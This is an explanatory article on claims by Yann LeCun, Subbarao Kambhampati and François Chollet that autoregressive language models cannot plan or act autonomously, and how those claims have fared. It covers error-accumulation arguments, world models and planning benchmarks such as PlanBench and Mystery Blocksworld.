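# Claims that autoregressive language models cannot plan or act autonomously, and how they have fared

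## Next-token prediction and the claims made about it in 2022 and 2023

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Large language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learned to make these predictions from enormous collections of human writing. To write, a model uses the probabilities to pick the next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call such models autoregressive.

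In 2022 and 2023, as language models were reaching the general public, Yann LeCun, Subbarao Kambhampati and François Chollet argued, in different ways, that these models could not plan, find their own mistakes or handle tasks unlike those in their training data. Language models have changed a great deal since then, but people use "autoregressive language model" for several things, and only some of those have changed. Whether the critics were right depends partly on experiments and partly on which of these things they were talking about.

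### How an autoregressive model writes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network takes in the phrase and returns a probability for each possible next word. In their simplified example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws a word at random, in proportion to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the end of the phrase and runs the network again on the longer text, and "the" gets 0.77, "your" 0.17 and "our" 0.04. This repeats until the program draws a special marker that ends the response. A setting called temperature controls how often the program chooses a less probable word over the most probable one.

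Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and is split into 27 tokens.

The loop only ever adds. Once the program has drawn a token, that token stays, and every later prediction takes it as given, right or wrong. Nor does the network keep private notes between steps. A 2023 forum post, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, puts weight on this: any concept or strategy has to arise inside the computation for a single token, and the next step starts again from the text. (The same text gives the same computation, though, so the network can rebuild at each step whatever it had worked out before.)

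In symbols, the probability that the model gives the response $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_n \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over text can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, however the text was produced. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this the most tempting defence of autoregressive models. Some next-token predictor would produce exactly the same texts as a flawless planner, with the same frequencies, so writing one token at a time does not by itself limit what a model can write. The chain rule does not show whether a network of realistic size could be that predictor, or whether any known training method would find it.

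### Four things people mean by "autoregressive"

Strictly, "autoregressive" refers to the loop just described, a way of generating text. In arguments about what language models can do, people often use it to include the training method, the network, or the whole product as well.

Training begins with a task that looks much like generating text. Engineers feed the network human text and adjust its weights, token by token, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In this training, the network always receives the true preceding text and never its own output, an arrangement known as teacher forcing. When generating text, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch can cause a run of errors, since the model may have to continue a kind of text unlike any in its training data.

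Bachmann and Nagarajan think the debate has suffered from confusing two kinds of failure. In the first, training produces an accurate predictor, but small errors add up over long answers. Such a model has in a sense learned the plan, and software around it could recover the plan by checking each step and backing up after an error. In the second, training never produces an accurate predictor, so such software will not help. They built a simple path-finding task on which the second failure occurs, and found that training the model to predict several tokens ahead fixed it in some settings. The fault there lay with the training objective. A commenter quoted in the 2023 forum post similarly blamed pure imitation of human text, arguing that a model that had seen many of its own mistakes followed by corrections could stay coherent for a long time while still writing one token after another.

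The training objective has also changed. Jurafsky and Martin list four stages in training a current model. It learns to predict ordinary text, then to predict good responses to instructions, then to give answers that people prefer, and finally to solve problems with checkable answers, through reinforcement learning that rewards correct ones. A model that has been through all four stages still writes autoregressively, but it no longer purely imitates text.

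Most language models use a network design called the transformer, but older recurrent networks and newer state-space models fit into the same generating loop equally well, so Jurafsky and Martin can describe the loop while treating the network as a black box. Some criticisms are about the network rather than the loop. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) objected that these models do a fixed amount of computation per token, which is a point about a single pass through the network. But the path-finding failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported appeared in both a transformer and Mamba, a state-space model, which is a reason not to blame the transformer for it.

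Finally, in ordinary speech people also call the complete system a language model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the model itself as the part that takes text in and puts text out, with no memory between calls. The model answers one prompt and stops. Anything that searches the web, runs a program or remembers last week's conversation is a model plus other software.

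The critics recognized this distinction. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a 2024 paper from Kambhampati's group, states it in its title. LeCun's MIT slides include a design in which a separate planner works out the content of an answer and an autoregressive model only turns it into words. So neither man was claiming that a system containing an autoregressive model could never plan.

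### The models of the time, and what came after

The models that critics could test in 2022 and 2023 ranged from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, before some of the claims and after others. These models wrote fluent prose, answered factual questions with a mix of correct and invented information, and produced short pieces of working code. LeCun considered them good for writing assistance, first drafts, stylistic polishing and help with code, but not for facts, reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5, as even Konstantine Arkoudas granted in his paper "GPT-4 Can't Reason" (abstract reprinted in Language Log's *LLMs can't reason?*). In a chess game in the comments under the 2023 forum post, GPT-4 played Black against the engine Stockfish and made two dozen legal moves, clearly better than GPT-3.5 had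 managed. It then had the king and rooks on the wrong squares, and all three replies it suggested were illegal. That was one game with one prompt, but it was common for the models to play competently for a while and then be confidently wrong about the position.

Most people used and tested these models by giving them a question and grading the reply. Several later developments changed that.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. In 2022 researchers found that they could get models to write one by including worked examples in the prompt, with the reasoning spelled out, and that this helped on tasks such as arithmetic word problems. It may help because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and takes its own earlier output as input. Writing more text therefore allows more steps of computation, and later steps can use the partial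 results already written.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought without special prompting. The main method is the reinforcement learning mentioned above. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. Because the reward depends on the outcome, the model can learn methods that nobody wrote out for it to copy.

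An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a model is asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was first made for. The model writes a search command, and software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The result gives the program's name, Front Row. The model's next search finds nothing under that name, so it tries "Front Row (software)" and finds the answer, the keyboard function keys. The model is still predicting tokens, since the commands are also text that it writes.

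The software that runs this loop is called the harness. It calls the model, carries out the commands, supplies instructions and memory, and controls when the loop stops. (Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop itself and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", but the broader sense is common and is the one used here.) Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score measures the model and harness together. The same model can do noticeably better or worse in a different harness.

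### The critics and their claims

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, wanted to replace autoregressive models with systems that choose their actions by predicting the consequences. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, came from automated planning and tested language models on that field's standard problems. Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, had published a set of abstract puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up new skills rather than how many it already has.

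Put in a form that an experiment could bear on, their main claims were these:

1. Errors accumulate. Every token carries some risk of taking the answer off course, and the model does not find its way back, so the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length (LeCun).
2. Plans are retrieved. The model produces something resembling plans it has met before, and should therefore fail when a problem keeps its logic but changes its wording (Kambhampati).
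3. Self-correction fails. If the model reviews its own answer with no outside help, the answer does not reliably get better (Kambhampati).
4. New tasks defeat the model. Performance collapses on problems whose rules the training data did not contain, even when people find them easy (Chollet).
5. Autonomous action is out of reach. The model cannot pursue a goal through a long series of actions without a person to steer it (chiefly LeCun).

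The scope of the critics' claims varied, sometimes within a few months. In the abstract for a May 2023 talk, listed by the Kempner Institute, LeCun limited his claim to current architectures, writing that they "fall short" on reasoning and planning. In his July slides, he called autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem unfixable without a major redesign. He added in a post that October that larger models and more data would not cure their weakness at planning. Kambhampati's experiments, as he recounted them in Communications of the ACM, covered GPT-3 in the summer of 2022 and later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The line under the title of that article, *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, made a much broader claim: nothing in how language models are trained or used suggested that they could do principled reasoning of any type.

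### How to score a claim of this kind

Each claim needs three verdicts, because it can be true of one thing and false of another.

One way to judge these claims is as descriptions of the models of the time, roughly GPT-3 to GPT-4, as people then used them. Tests from the period settle whether the claims were right in this sense. If GPT-4 could not solve a certain planning problem, a critic who said so in 2023 was right, even if a model can solve it in 2026.

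Some claims cover every model that writes token by token, whatever its size or training. Repeated failure is good evidence that such models do not yet plan or act autonomously, but weak evidence that they cannot, since the models that failed are only the ones built so far. To show that they cannot, a critic has to name something that all these models share and show that it causes the failure. By the chain rule, token-by-token writing alone excludes nothing, so the argument needs a further premise about the network's limits, what training can find, or how errors spread. One genuine counterexample would refute the claim, though an answer memorised from the training data would not count. Whether a reasoning model belongs to the class the critics had in mind is also open to dispute.

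The remaining verdict concerns systems that combine a model with tools, memory or a separate program that checks its answers. Their success may reveal little about the model alone. If a checker rejects forty bad plans and accepts the forty-first, the system has solved the problem, but the model may still be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one.

Test scores need careful reading under all three headings. Anthropic's engineers report that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, it is usually because the task is broken. For example, the grader may expect a file in a location that the instructions never mentioned. Anthropic sells such models, and its engineers were describing recent ones; a score of zero from GPT-3 was much less surprising. The word "can" is also ambiguous. An agent that succeeds on three attempts in four will almost certainly succeed at least once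 in ten attempts, but it will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, but anyone who plans to let the model work alone needs to know how consistently it succeeds.

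## LeCun: errors accumulate and there is no world model

LeCun's criticism of language models grew out of his proposal for machines that learn how the world works mostly by watching it and then use that knowledge to plan. He made the proposal in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper posted that June, five months before ChatGPT came out. In a short passage, he gave two reasons for thinking that larger language models would not become such machines. First, he wrote, predicting tokens works for text, where the possible next tokens come from a finite dictionary, but not for video. Second, the models could barely reason, because nothing in them searched for a course of action that would reach a goal.

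LeCun's argument that errors accumulate, now his best known, is separate from these two reasons. He made it in posts and slides from March 2023 onwards.

### The accumulation formula

LeCun made the argument at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory experience to understand anything, and repeated it in a thread of posts. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably make mistakes"), has a copy of the thread.

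Picture all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. Each new token either stays inside the smaller tree or steps out of it. Let $e_i$ be the probability that token $i$ steps out, given that the earlier tokens all stayed in. If there is no way back, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct only when every token stays in:

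$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

If the risk is the same $e$ at every token, this becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n \approx \exp(-en)$$

Suppose one token in a thousand is wrong ($e = 0.001$). The chance of a correct answer falls to about 50% after 700 tokens, 37% after 1,000, and 0.0045% after 10,000.

LeCun granted that training makes $e$ smaller, and that learning from human preferences may do so too, but held that neither removes the problem. He is right in the sense that, for any fixed $e$ above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. But cutting $e$ tenfold allows answers to be ten times as long with the same chance of being correct. With $e = 0.0001$, that chance falls to 37% at 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000. People need answers of finite length, so the models are "doomed" only if $e$ stays too high for the lengths people need. *Why Energy-Based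 Models?* (Miranda, 2026) suggests that the large laboratories have lowered $e$ with more data and computing power, until the usable length (roughly $1/e$ tokens) exceeded what most users wanted.

An earlier post by Miranda, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), says the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview, quoted at length in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. His slides from MIT in July 2023 and Harvard in March 2024 show the formula without that caveat. By September 2025, when PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported on another of his talks, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", but it still called the problem unfixable without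 a major redesign.

The formula requires only that the risk of an error at each token stay the same for an answer that has been correct so far, which is a weaker condition than full independence. If the hard decisions come early and the risk then shrinks fast enough, the probability that the whole answer is correct levels off above zero however long the answer gets.

Whether errors are permanent, as the argument assumes, depends on what $e$ counts. Suppose a model writes that 9 times 7 is 62, then that this was a slip and the product is 63. If a reader accepts the whole answer as correct, the model never left the tree of correct answers, and the slip doesn't count towards $e$. On this reading errors are permanent by definition, but $e$ is the rate of errors that are never repaired, which could be tiny even in a model that slips often. If $e$ is instead the rate of all slips, it might well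 be one in a thousand, but then the formula holds only if the model never repairs one. The formula gives alarming numbers only if one takes the size of $e$ from the second reading and the permanence of errors from the first. How often models repair their slips has to be measured by experiment.

LeCun had a reason to think $e$ would stay high on some prompts. In the same interview he said that developers might train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, because people ask similar things. But he said the remaining prompts are far too many to cover, and that the model would produce "complete nonsense" when given one unlike anything in its training. This is a claim about how well models generalise, and it could be true even if the formula were useless.

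### The same effort for every token

*Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun's objection that language models spend a fixed amount of computation on each token. He says one can calculate the computation behind an answer in advance from the size of the network and the number of tokens, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. If asked for a one-word reply on whether a number is prime, the model gets one pass through its layers for a 300-digit number, the same as for 7.

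LeCun argued that language models have only what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is quick and automatic, and lack System 2, which is slow and deliberate. People use both, so a strong chess player can beat a novice without really thinking but needs time against an equal. In the MIT slides, he contrasted a model's constant number of steps with the chains of reasoning of any length that he credited to humans and many animals.

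This argument is strongest against models that answer immediately, as most did in 2023, because a model does more computation when it writes out a chain of thought. LeCun objected that the amount of computation should depend on the difficulty of the problem, and that the thinking should happen in a more abstract form than words.

### Planning needs a world model

In a post quoted by Gizmodo, LeCun said he had been making the argument about planning since at least 2016. A world model, in his sense, takes the present state and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. Planning means trying out sequences of actions in the world model before acting, and picking one that has a good predicted outcome. In the 2022 paper, LeCun compared a human learner driver with a self-driving system trained by trial and error. The system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend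 too fast ends badly, while the human already knows enough physics to foresee the skid.

LeCun thought language models didn't work out what to say before writing it. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared them to someone who is busy with something else and answers an easy question without stopping to think. By contrast, he said, a bilingual speaker works out what to say about a mathematical idea more or less independently of whether they will say it in French or English. Fridman objected that a system could write one token at a time and still be profound if the world model behind the tokens were good enough. LeCun answered that this assumed the system had a world model.

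That reply makes the main objection about what the network has learned, and the token-by-token loop secondary. A language model that did acquire a world model would escape the objection. On whether it could acquire one from text, LeCun said "Most probably no", because language carries too little information.

LeCun supported this with a calculation on his Harvard slides. He estimated that a large model is trained on $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. With two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about ten bytes a second, the child has taken in $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ bytes, about 50 times as much.

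These numbers have not held up well. Fridman pointed out that text is already highly compressed, so a byte of it may hold far more information than a byte of vision. The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is about ten times lower than LeCun's. LeCun's own slides for September 2025, as PPC Land reported them, gave the child $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, a tenth of the earlier figure, and the language model $0.9 \times 10^{14}$, which nearly closed the fiftyfold gap. Counting bytes can't settle his remaining claim, that much of what people know about the physical world never gets written down.

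LeCun also didn't think it would help to train the same kind of model on video. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame. If a camera pans across a room, a model might reasonably predict more wall, but it can't predict the texture of a carpet that hasn't yet come into view. LeCun said that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years trying to train systems to predict video in full detail, essentially without success.

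### What LeCun wanted to build instead

His answer was to predict less. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one network turns what the system perceives into an abstract summary, and another predicts the summary of what comes next. The summary can leave out the carpet. A JEPA trained on video would serve as the world model in a larger design, which LeCun set out in 2022. When that system has to think about what to do, it goes through these steps:

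1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, $s_0$, from the sensors.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}$.
3. The world model works out where they would lead, one step at a time: $s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$.
4. A cost module scores each predicted state, and the scores add up to a total, $\sum_t C(s_t)$. Part of the cost is built in and can't change. Meta AI's summary gives wasting energy as an example. The rest comes from a trained "critic" that estimates costs further ahead.
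5. The actor changes the actions to bring the total down, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has a good plan. When the cost varies smoothly with the actions, the system can calculate which way to adjust each one. Otherwise it has to search among alternatives, as a chess program does.
6. The system carries out only the first action or the first few, looks at the world again and makes a new plan.

A short-term memory stores the states and costs so that the critic can learn from them, and a "configurator" sets up the other modules for each task. Engineers have long controlled machines with a loop of this kind, called model-predictive control, but in LeCun's version the system learns the world model and the cost function. After planning its way through a task many times, it could also train a faster module to produce the same actions directly, much as a driver with practice stops having to think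 about changing gear.

The cost function defines the goal, so changing the goal means changing what the system minimises. This probably explains the paper's remark that giving a language model a goal on the fly was "essentially impossible", which reads oddly now that people give agents goals in a sentence or two. LeCun seems to have meant a goal in the stricter sense of a quantity that the system reduces as it plans. In LeCun's sketch of a conversational version, such quantities would measure how well a planned answer did the task and whether it was accurate and inoffensive.

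Much of this did not exist. LeCun wrote in 2022 that the configurator was the "most mysterious" part, and that getting the whole design to work would probably take many years. Long plans also need several levels of detail. His usual example was a trip from his office in New York to Paris. He would first plan to get to the airport and catch a plane, and only later plan to stand up and walk to the lift. In the 2024 interview he said that nobody knew how to train a system to find such levels itself.

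Errors can also accumulate in LeCun's design. Step 3 feeds each prediction into the next, so a small mistake about the first state can make the prediction of the tenth wrong, and LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems. Step 6 limits this by having the system observe the real world again before its predictions have drifted far. A language model running as an agent gets some of the same protection because it receives the result of each action before it writes the next.

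### Predictions with dates

In May 2023, according to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), LeCun said that autoregressive language models had a very short shelf life and that in five years "no one in their right mind" would use them. As of December 2026, this forecast for May 2028 looks very unlikely to come true, since the leading models still generate one token at a time. Miranda, who is sympathetic to LeCun's alternative, wrote in June 2026 that AI agents now routinely carried out long sequences of actions, although the architecture had not fundamentally changed.

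*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun's prediction, made in the March 2024 interview, that "over the next few years" many systems would plan an answer before giving it, using a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. He was right about the ability, since reasoning models became standard within about two years. But these models plan by generating more tokens autoregressively, while LeCun had described a search through abstract representations that would be turned into words only at the end.

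LeCun's forecasts for human-level AI are harder to score. In July 2023 he said it would take "years to decades", a range that almost any outcome would fit. He was more definite in the 2024 interview, saying that machines that could learn from video, remember, reason and plan at several levels would take "at least a decade and probably much more". That forecast will be wrong if someone builds such a machine before 2034, but it can't be confirmed until then.

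## Kambhampati: models retrieve plans instead of making them

LeCun argued mostly from the design of language models, while Kambhampati and his students gave the models planning problems and counted how many they solved. The field of automated planning already had programs that reliably solve its standard problems and programs that check a plan step by step, so nobody had to judge whether a plan sounded sensible.

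### A planning problem worked through

Classical planning is the simplest kind of planning, in which the planner knows the whole situation and every action has a predictable result. A problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before the action can happen, and effects, facts that the action makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state that meets the goal.

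In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks around on a table, one at a time. A block is "clear" if it has nothing on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

- **Pick up** a block from the table. The block must be clear and the hand empty.
- **Unstack** a block from another block. The block must be clear and the hand empty.
- **Put down** the block in the hand on the table.
- **Stack** the block in the hand on another block, which must be clear.

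Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) used problems like this one in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. The red block is on the blue block, the yellow block is on the orange block, and the blue and orange blocks are on the table. The hand is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the red block.

The goal mentions only orange and red, so it is tempting to start by picking up orange. The rules forbid this, because yellow is on top of it. This plan works:

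1. Unstack yellow from orange. Yellow is clear and the hand is empty, so the move is legal. Orange is now clear.
2. Put yellow down on the table. The hand is empty again.
3. Pick up orange, which is now clear.
4. Stack orange on red. Red is clear, so the move is legal, and the goal now holds.

A less obvious mistake at step 2 would be to put yellow on red, which is legal but would stop orange from going there. Kambhampati thought that handling such interactions, where one reasonable step prevents another, was the part of planning that language models could not do.

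GPT-4 solved this problem in six steps, two more than necessary, because it also took red off blue and put it on the table. That passed as a valid plan. GPT-4 produced the same six steps when the prompt asked for the quickest plan, and that answer failed.

### How PlanBench works

The group's 2022 test grew into a benchmark called PlanBench, with eight kinds of task and about 26,250 prompts. A program generates random start states and goals in PDDL, the formal language that planning software reads. A translator then turns each fact and action into English using fixed templates. The prompt gives all the rules, usually followed by one solved example, and ends with a new problem.

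The model writes its plan with one action per line. The translator turns these lines back into PDDL, and a plan validator called VAL checks each action's preconditions in order, updating the state as it goes. The plan passes if every action is legal and the final state meets the goal.

The prompt contains everything needed to solve the problem, so a model can't fail because it lacks some fact about blocks. This differs from a task like planning a wedding, where a reader may accept any list that looks reasonable.

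In other tasks in the set, the model has to find the most efficient plan, predict the result of some actions, or make a new plan after something unexpected happens. Some tasks are much easier than planning. In one, the new problem differs from the solved example only in the order of the parts of the goal, so the model just has to copy the plan. GPT-3 did this correctly 77% of the time.

### The scores in 2022 and 2023

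GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 Blocksworld problems when it had to produce its own plans. Valmeekam and colleagues called this dismal, but said they were not claiming that language models could never reason well about actions and change.

The problems were small, with three to five blocks, and most had a solution of eight steps or fewer. The February 2023 version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reported that Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, took an average of 0.149 seconds to find the shortest plan. Neither GPT-3 nor a version trained to follow instructions solved any of the problems with five blocks.

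GPT-4 did much better. In the final version of that study, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues found that it solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems without an example and 206 with one. GPT-3.5 solved 8 and 37 respectively. The study also included Logistics, a standard problem in which trucks move packages within cities and aeroplanes move them between cities. GPT-4 solved 15 of 200 Logistics problems without an example and 28 with one.

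The group reported that GPT-4 averaged about 12% across the domains. This widely quoted figure includes two versions of Blocksworld with the words changed, on which GPT-4 scored close to zero. GPT-4 averaged about 23% on ordinary Blocksworld and Logistics.

Extra training on solved Blocksworld problems, drawn from a set of 1,000, raised the number of test problems GPT-3 solved from 6 to 122 out of 600. In its summary, the group described this effect as limited, which is fair if the standard is reliable planning, but it is a twentyfold improvement.

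For comparison, the group showed 50 people a solved example and then gave each of them one Blocksworld problem. Thirty-nine (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, though the task didn't require it. GPT-4, also given one example, solved 34% of problems.

So Kambhampati was right that the models of the time could not plan reliably by themselves, even on problems that most people could solve. But GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems, and he needed to explain how.

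### Retrieval and the renamed blocks

His explanation was approximate retrieval, in which the model produces text that resembles the plans in its training data rather than copying a stored plan. Sometimes the result happens to be valid. In slides for an April 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) illustrated this with the interview question of why manhole covers are round. Someone who has heard the answer before can give it without reasoning, and an interviewer may not be able to tell the difference.

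This makes success on familiar problems hard to interpret, since a model trained on much of the web may have seen something similar. Kambhampati needed problems that a model could solve by reasoning but not by retrieval. Mystery Blocksworld provides them by changing only the words used in Blocksworld. Drew McDermott had introduced renamed problems like these to the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing a particular domain.

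| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| unstack | feast |
| put down | succumb |
| stack | overcome |
| is clear | province |
| is on the table | planet |
| hand is empty | harmony |
| hand is holding | pain |
| is on top of | craves |

With the red, blue, orange and yellow blocks renamed a, b, c and d, the problem above now starts with a craving b and d craving c, and the goal is for c to crave a. The solution is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c and overcome c from a. Given one example to follow, GPT-4 began by feasting a from b and succumbing a. It then attacked d, which is illegal because it means picking up the yellow block from the table, and that block was still on the orange one.

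The disguise makes no difference to a planning program, which treats the names as arbitrary labels, but it made a great difference to GPT-4. The table shows how many of 600 problems GPT-4 solved in each version, including a second disguise that uses random strings of letters and digits.

| Version | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, in English | 210 | 206 |
| Mystery, misleading words | 1 | 26 |
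| Mystery, random strings | 0 | 12 |
| Blocksworld, in PDDL | 106 | 75 |
| Mystery, misleading words, in PDDL | 3 | 17 |

Kambhampati's argument from these results goes roughly as follows:

1. The renamed problems have the same possible states, legal moves and solutions as the originals.
2. A system that works out plans from the stated rules should therefore solve about as many of them.
3. GPT-4 solved far fewer.
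4. So GPT-4 was not working out most of its Blocksworld plans from the stated rules alone. It depended on the familiar words.
5. The best explanation for this dependence is that familiar words lead the model to text resembling plans it has already met.

The main objection is that a system that can plan might still do badly because the renamed text is hard to understand. In the disguised rules, for example, the condition for stacking one block on another becomes "Province other object, Pain object". A planning program doesn't have this difficulty because it doesn't read English, but people would probably slow down and make mistakes too. If so, the drop in GPT-4's score is partly due to trouble understanding the text, and doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 can't plan.

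In a preliminary test, Kambhampati gave five people one Mystery Blocksworld problem each, and all five solved it. He had offered them a $15 bonus on top of $10, and he concluded that people can reason carefully but often need an incentive. The test shows that the disguise doesn't make the problem impossible. But five people is a very small sample, and they could take their time, whereas GPT-4 usually had to start writing its plan at once.

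The PDDL scores help separate trouble with reading from trouble with planning. PDDL contains no clumsy English, yet the misleading names still cut GPT-4's score from 106 to 3 when the prompt included no example, so bad grammar can't be the whole explanation. But moving ordinary Blocksworld from English to PDDL also halved the score, though the logic and the main words stayed the same. The form of a problem therefore affected GPT-4's score even without misleading names.

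Chain-of-thought prompting also affected the two versions differently. The group showed GPT-4 an example that wrote out the full state before and after every action, with the reason the action was legal. This raised the score on ordinary Blocksworld only from 206 to 214, but on Mystery Blocksworld it went from 26 to 54. The group did not consider this a significant improvement, and a score of 54, or 9%, is still very poor. But the increase suggests that some of the difficulty came from keeping track of an unfamiliar situation.

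Results from early 2024 are better evidence for Kambhampati. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* reports that Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model from Anthropic, solved 356 of 600 ordinary problems without an example and none of the disguised ones. If reading the problems had been the main obstacle, we would expect a better model to make at least some progress on both.

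Two other findings are consistent with the models retrieving plans. The accuracy of an instruction-following version of GPT-3 fell sharply on problems it had already solved when the group replaced the example in the prompt with a different one. GPT-4 was not consistently better at problems with short solutions, which are easier for a planner that searches. Kambhampati expected this second result because a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, as LeCun had also pointed out.

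All this is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words. It doesn't settle whether the words helped it recall whole plans or helped it follow the rules while it did some planning of its own. It also doesn't cover later models. Within months, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on the same problems.

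### Letting the model guess and a program check

Kambhampati thought language models were useful for part of planning. He distinguished between knowing what actions exist and what they do, and assembling those actions into a sequence that works. He thought language models were good at the first because their training covered so much human knowledge. He believed many claims of planning ability came from confusing the two, or from tasks whose steps hardly interfered with each other.

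In the design he called LLM-Modulo, a model proposes plans and other programs check them:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. It translates the plan into whatever format each checking program needs.
3. The checkers, which Kambhampati called critics, examine the plan. "Hard" critics test whether it is correct, for example whether every action is legal or the trip stays within budget. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and a language model can do this job.
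4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it to the user.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare rejection, a list of errors or a suggested repair.

People help set up the rules for a new domain and clarify what the user wants, but they stay out of the loop. This is partly to save their time and partly because Kambhampati worried that a person who keeps telling a model what is wrong with its plan might end up doing the planning. He called this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

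The critics ensure that any plan the system returns is correct, as long as their rules are correct. The system may still fail to find a plan, because the model may never propose a valid one.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested a simple version of the loop, in which GPT-4 proposed plans and VAL pointed out errors. They used 50 problems per domain, all of which GPT-4 had previously failed, and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%), 35 of the Logistics problems (70%) and 5 of the Mystery Blocksworld problems (10%). The successful Blocksworld runs took 3.68 rounds on average.

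The later LLM-Modulo paper describes performance as improving "to" 82%, which could mislead readers who compare it with the original 34%, because the 82% covers only problems GPT-4 had failed earlier. If the same proportion held for all of its earlier failures, GPT-4's total on Blocksworld would be about 88%.

Some of this gain may come from having more attempts rather than from understanding the criticism. In the group's self-critique experiments, the model did about as well with less detailed feedback, according to Kambhampati's slides. He took the poor result on Mystery Blocksworld as further evidence of retrieval, but a model that struggles to read the disguised rules will also struggle with disguised feedback.

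The group also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that starts with a flawed plan and repairs it. On Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started with an empty plan, 20.1 with a random one and 8.9 with GPT-4's, so even GPT-4's wrong plans were often useful starting points. On Mystery Blocksworld, its plans were no better than an empty one. In a test with people, 48 participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions for Blocksworld did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or mental effort from 49 who worked without them.

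Travel planning was a more realistic test, with budgets and other constraints stated in ordinary language. The best existing methods had succeeded only 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The LLM-Modulo paper reports a sixfold improvement with no more than ten rounds of feedback, which is still a success rate of only about 4%.

For a problem like Blocksworld, it makes more sense to use a planning program alone, and Kambhampati agreed that this could be orders of magnitude more efficient. He included the language model because a planning program accepts only problems someone has written in its formal language, while a language model will suggest a plan for anything. It is also often easier to write several separate checks than one program that solves the whole problem.

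### What "autonomous" meant

Kambhampati used "autonomous mode" to mean that a model produces a plan with no outside program or person to check or correct it. He said language models could not do this or reliably verify their own plans. "Could not do this" has to mean "could not do this reliably", since GPT-4 solved 210 problems in this mode. The claim did not cover systems like LLM-Modulo.

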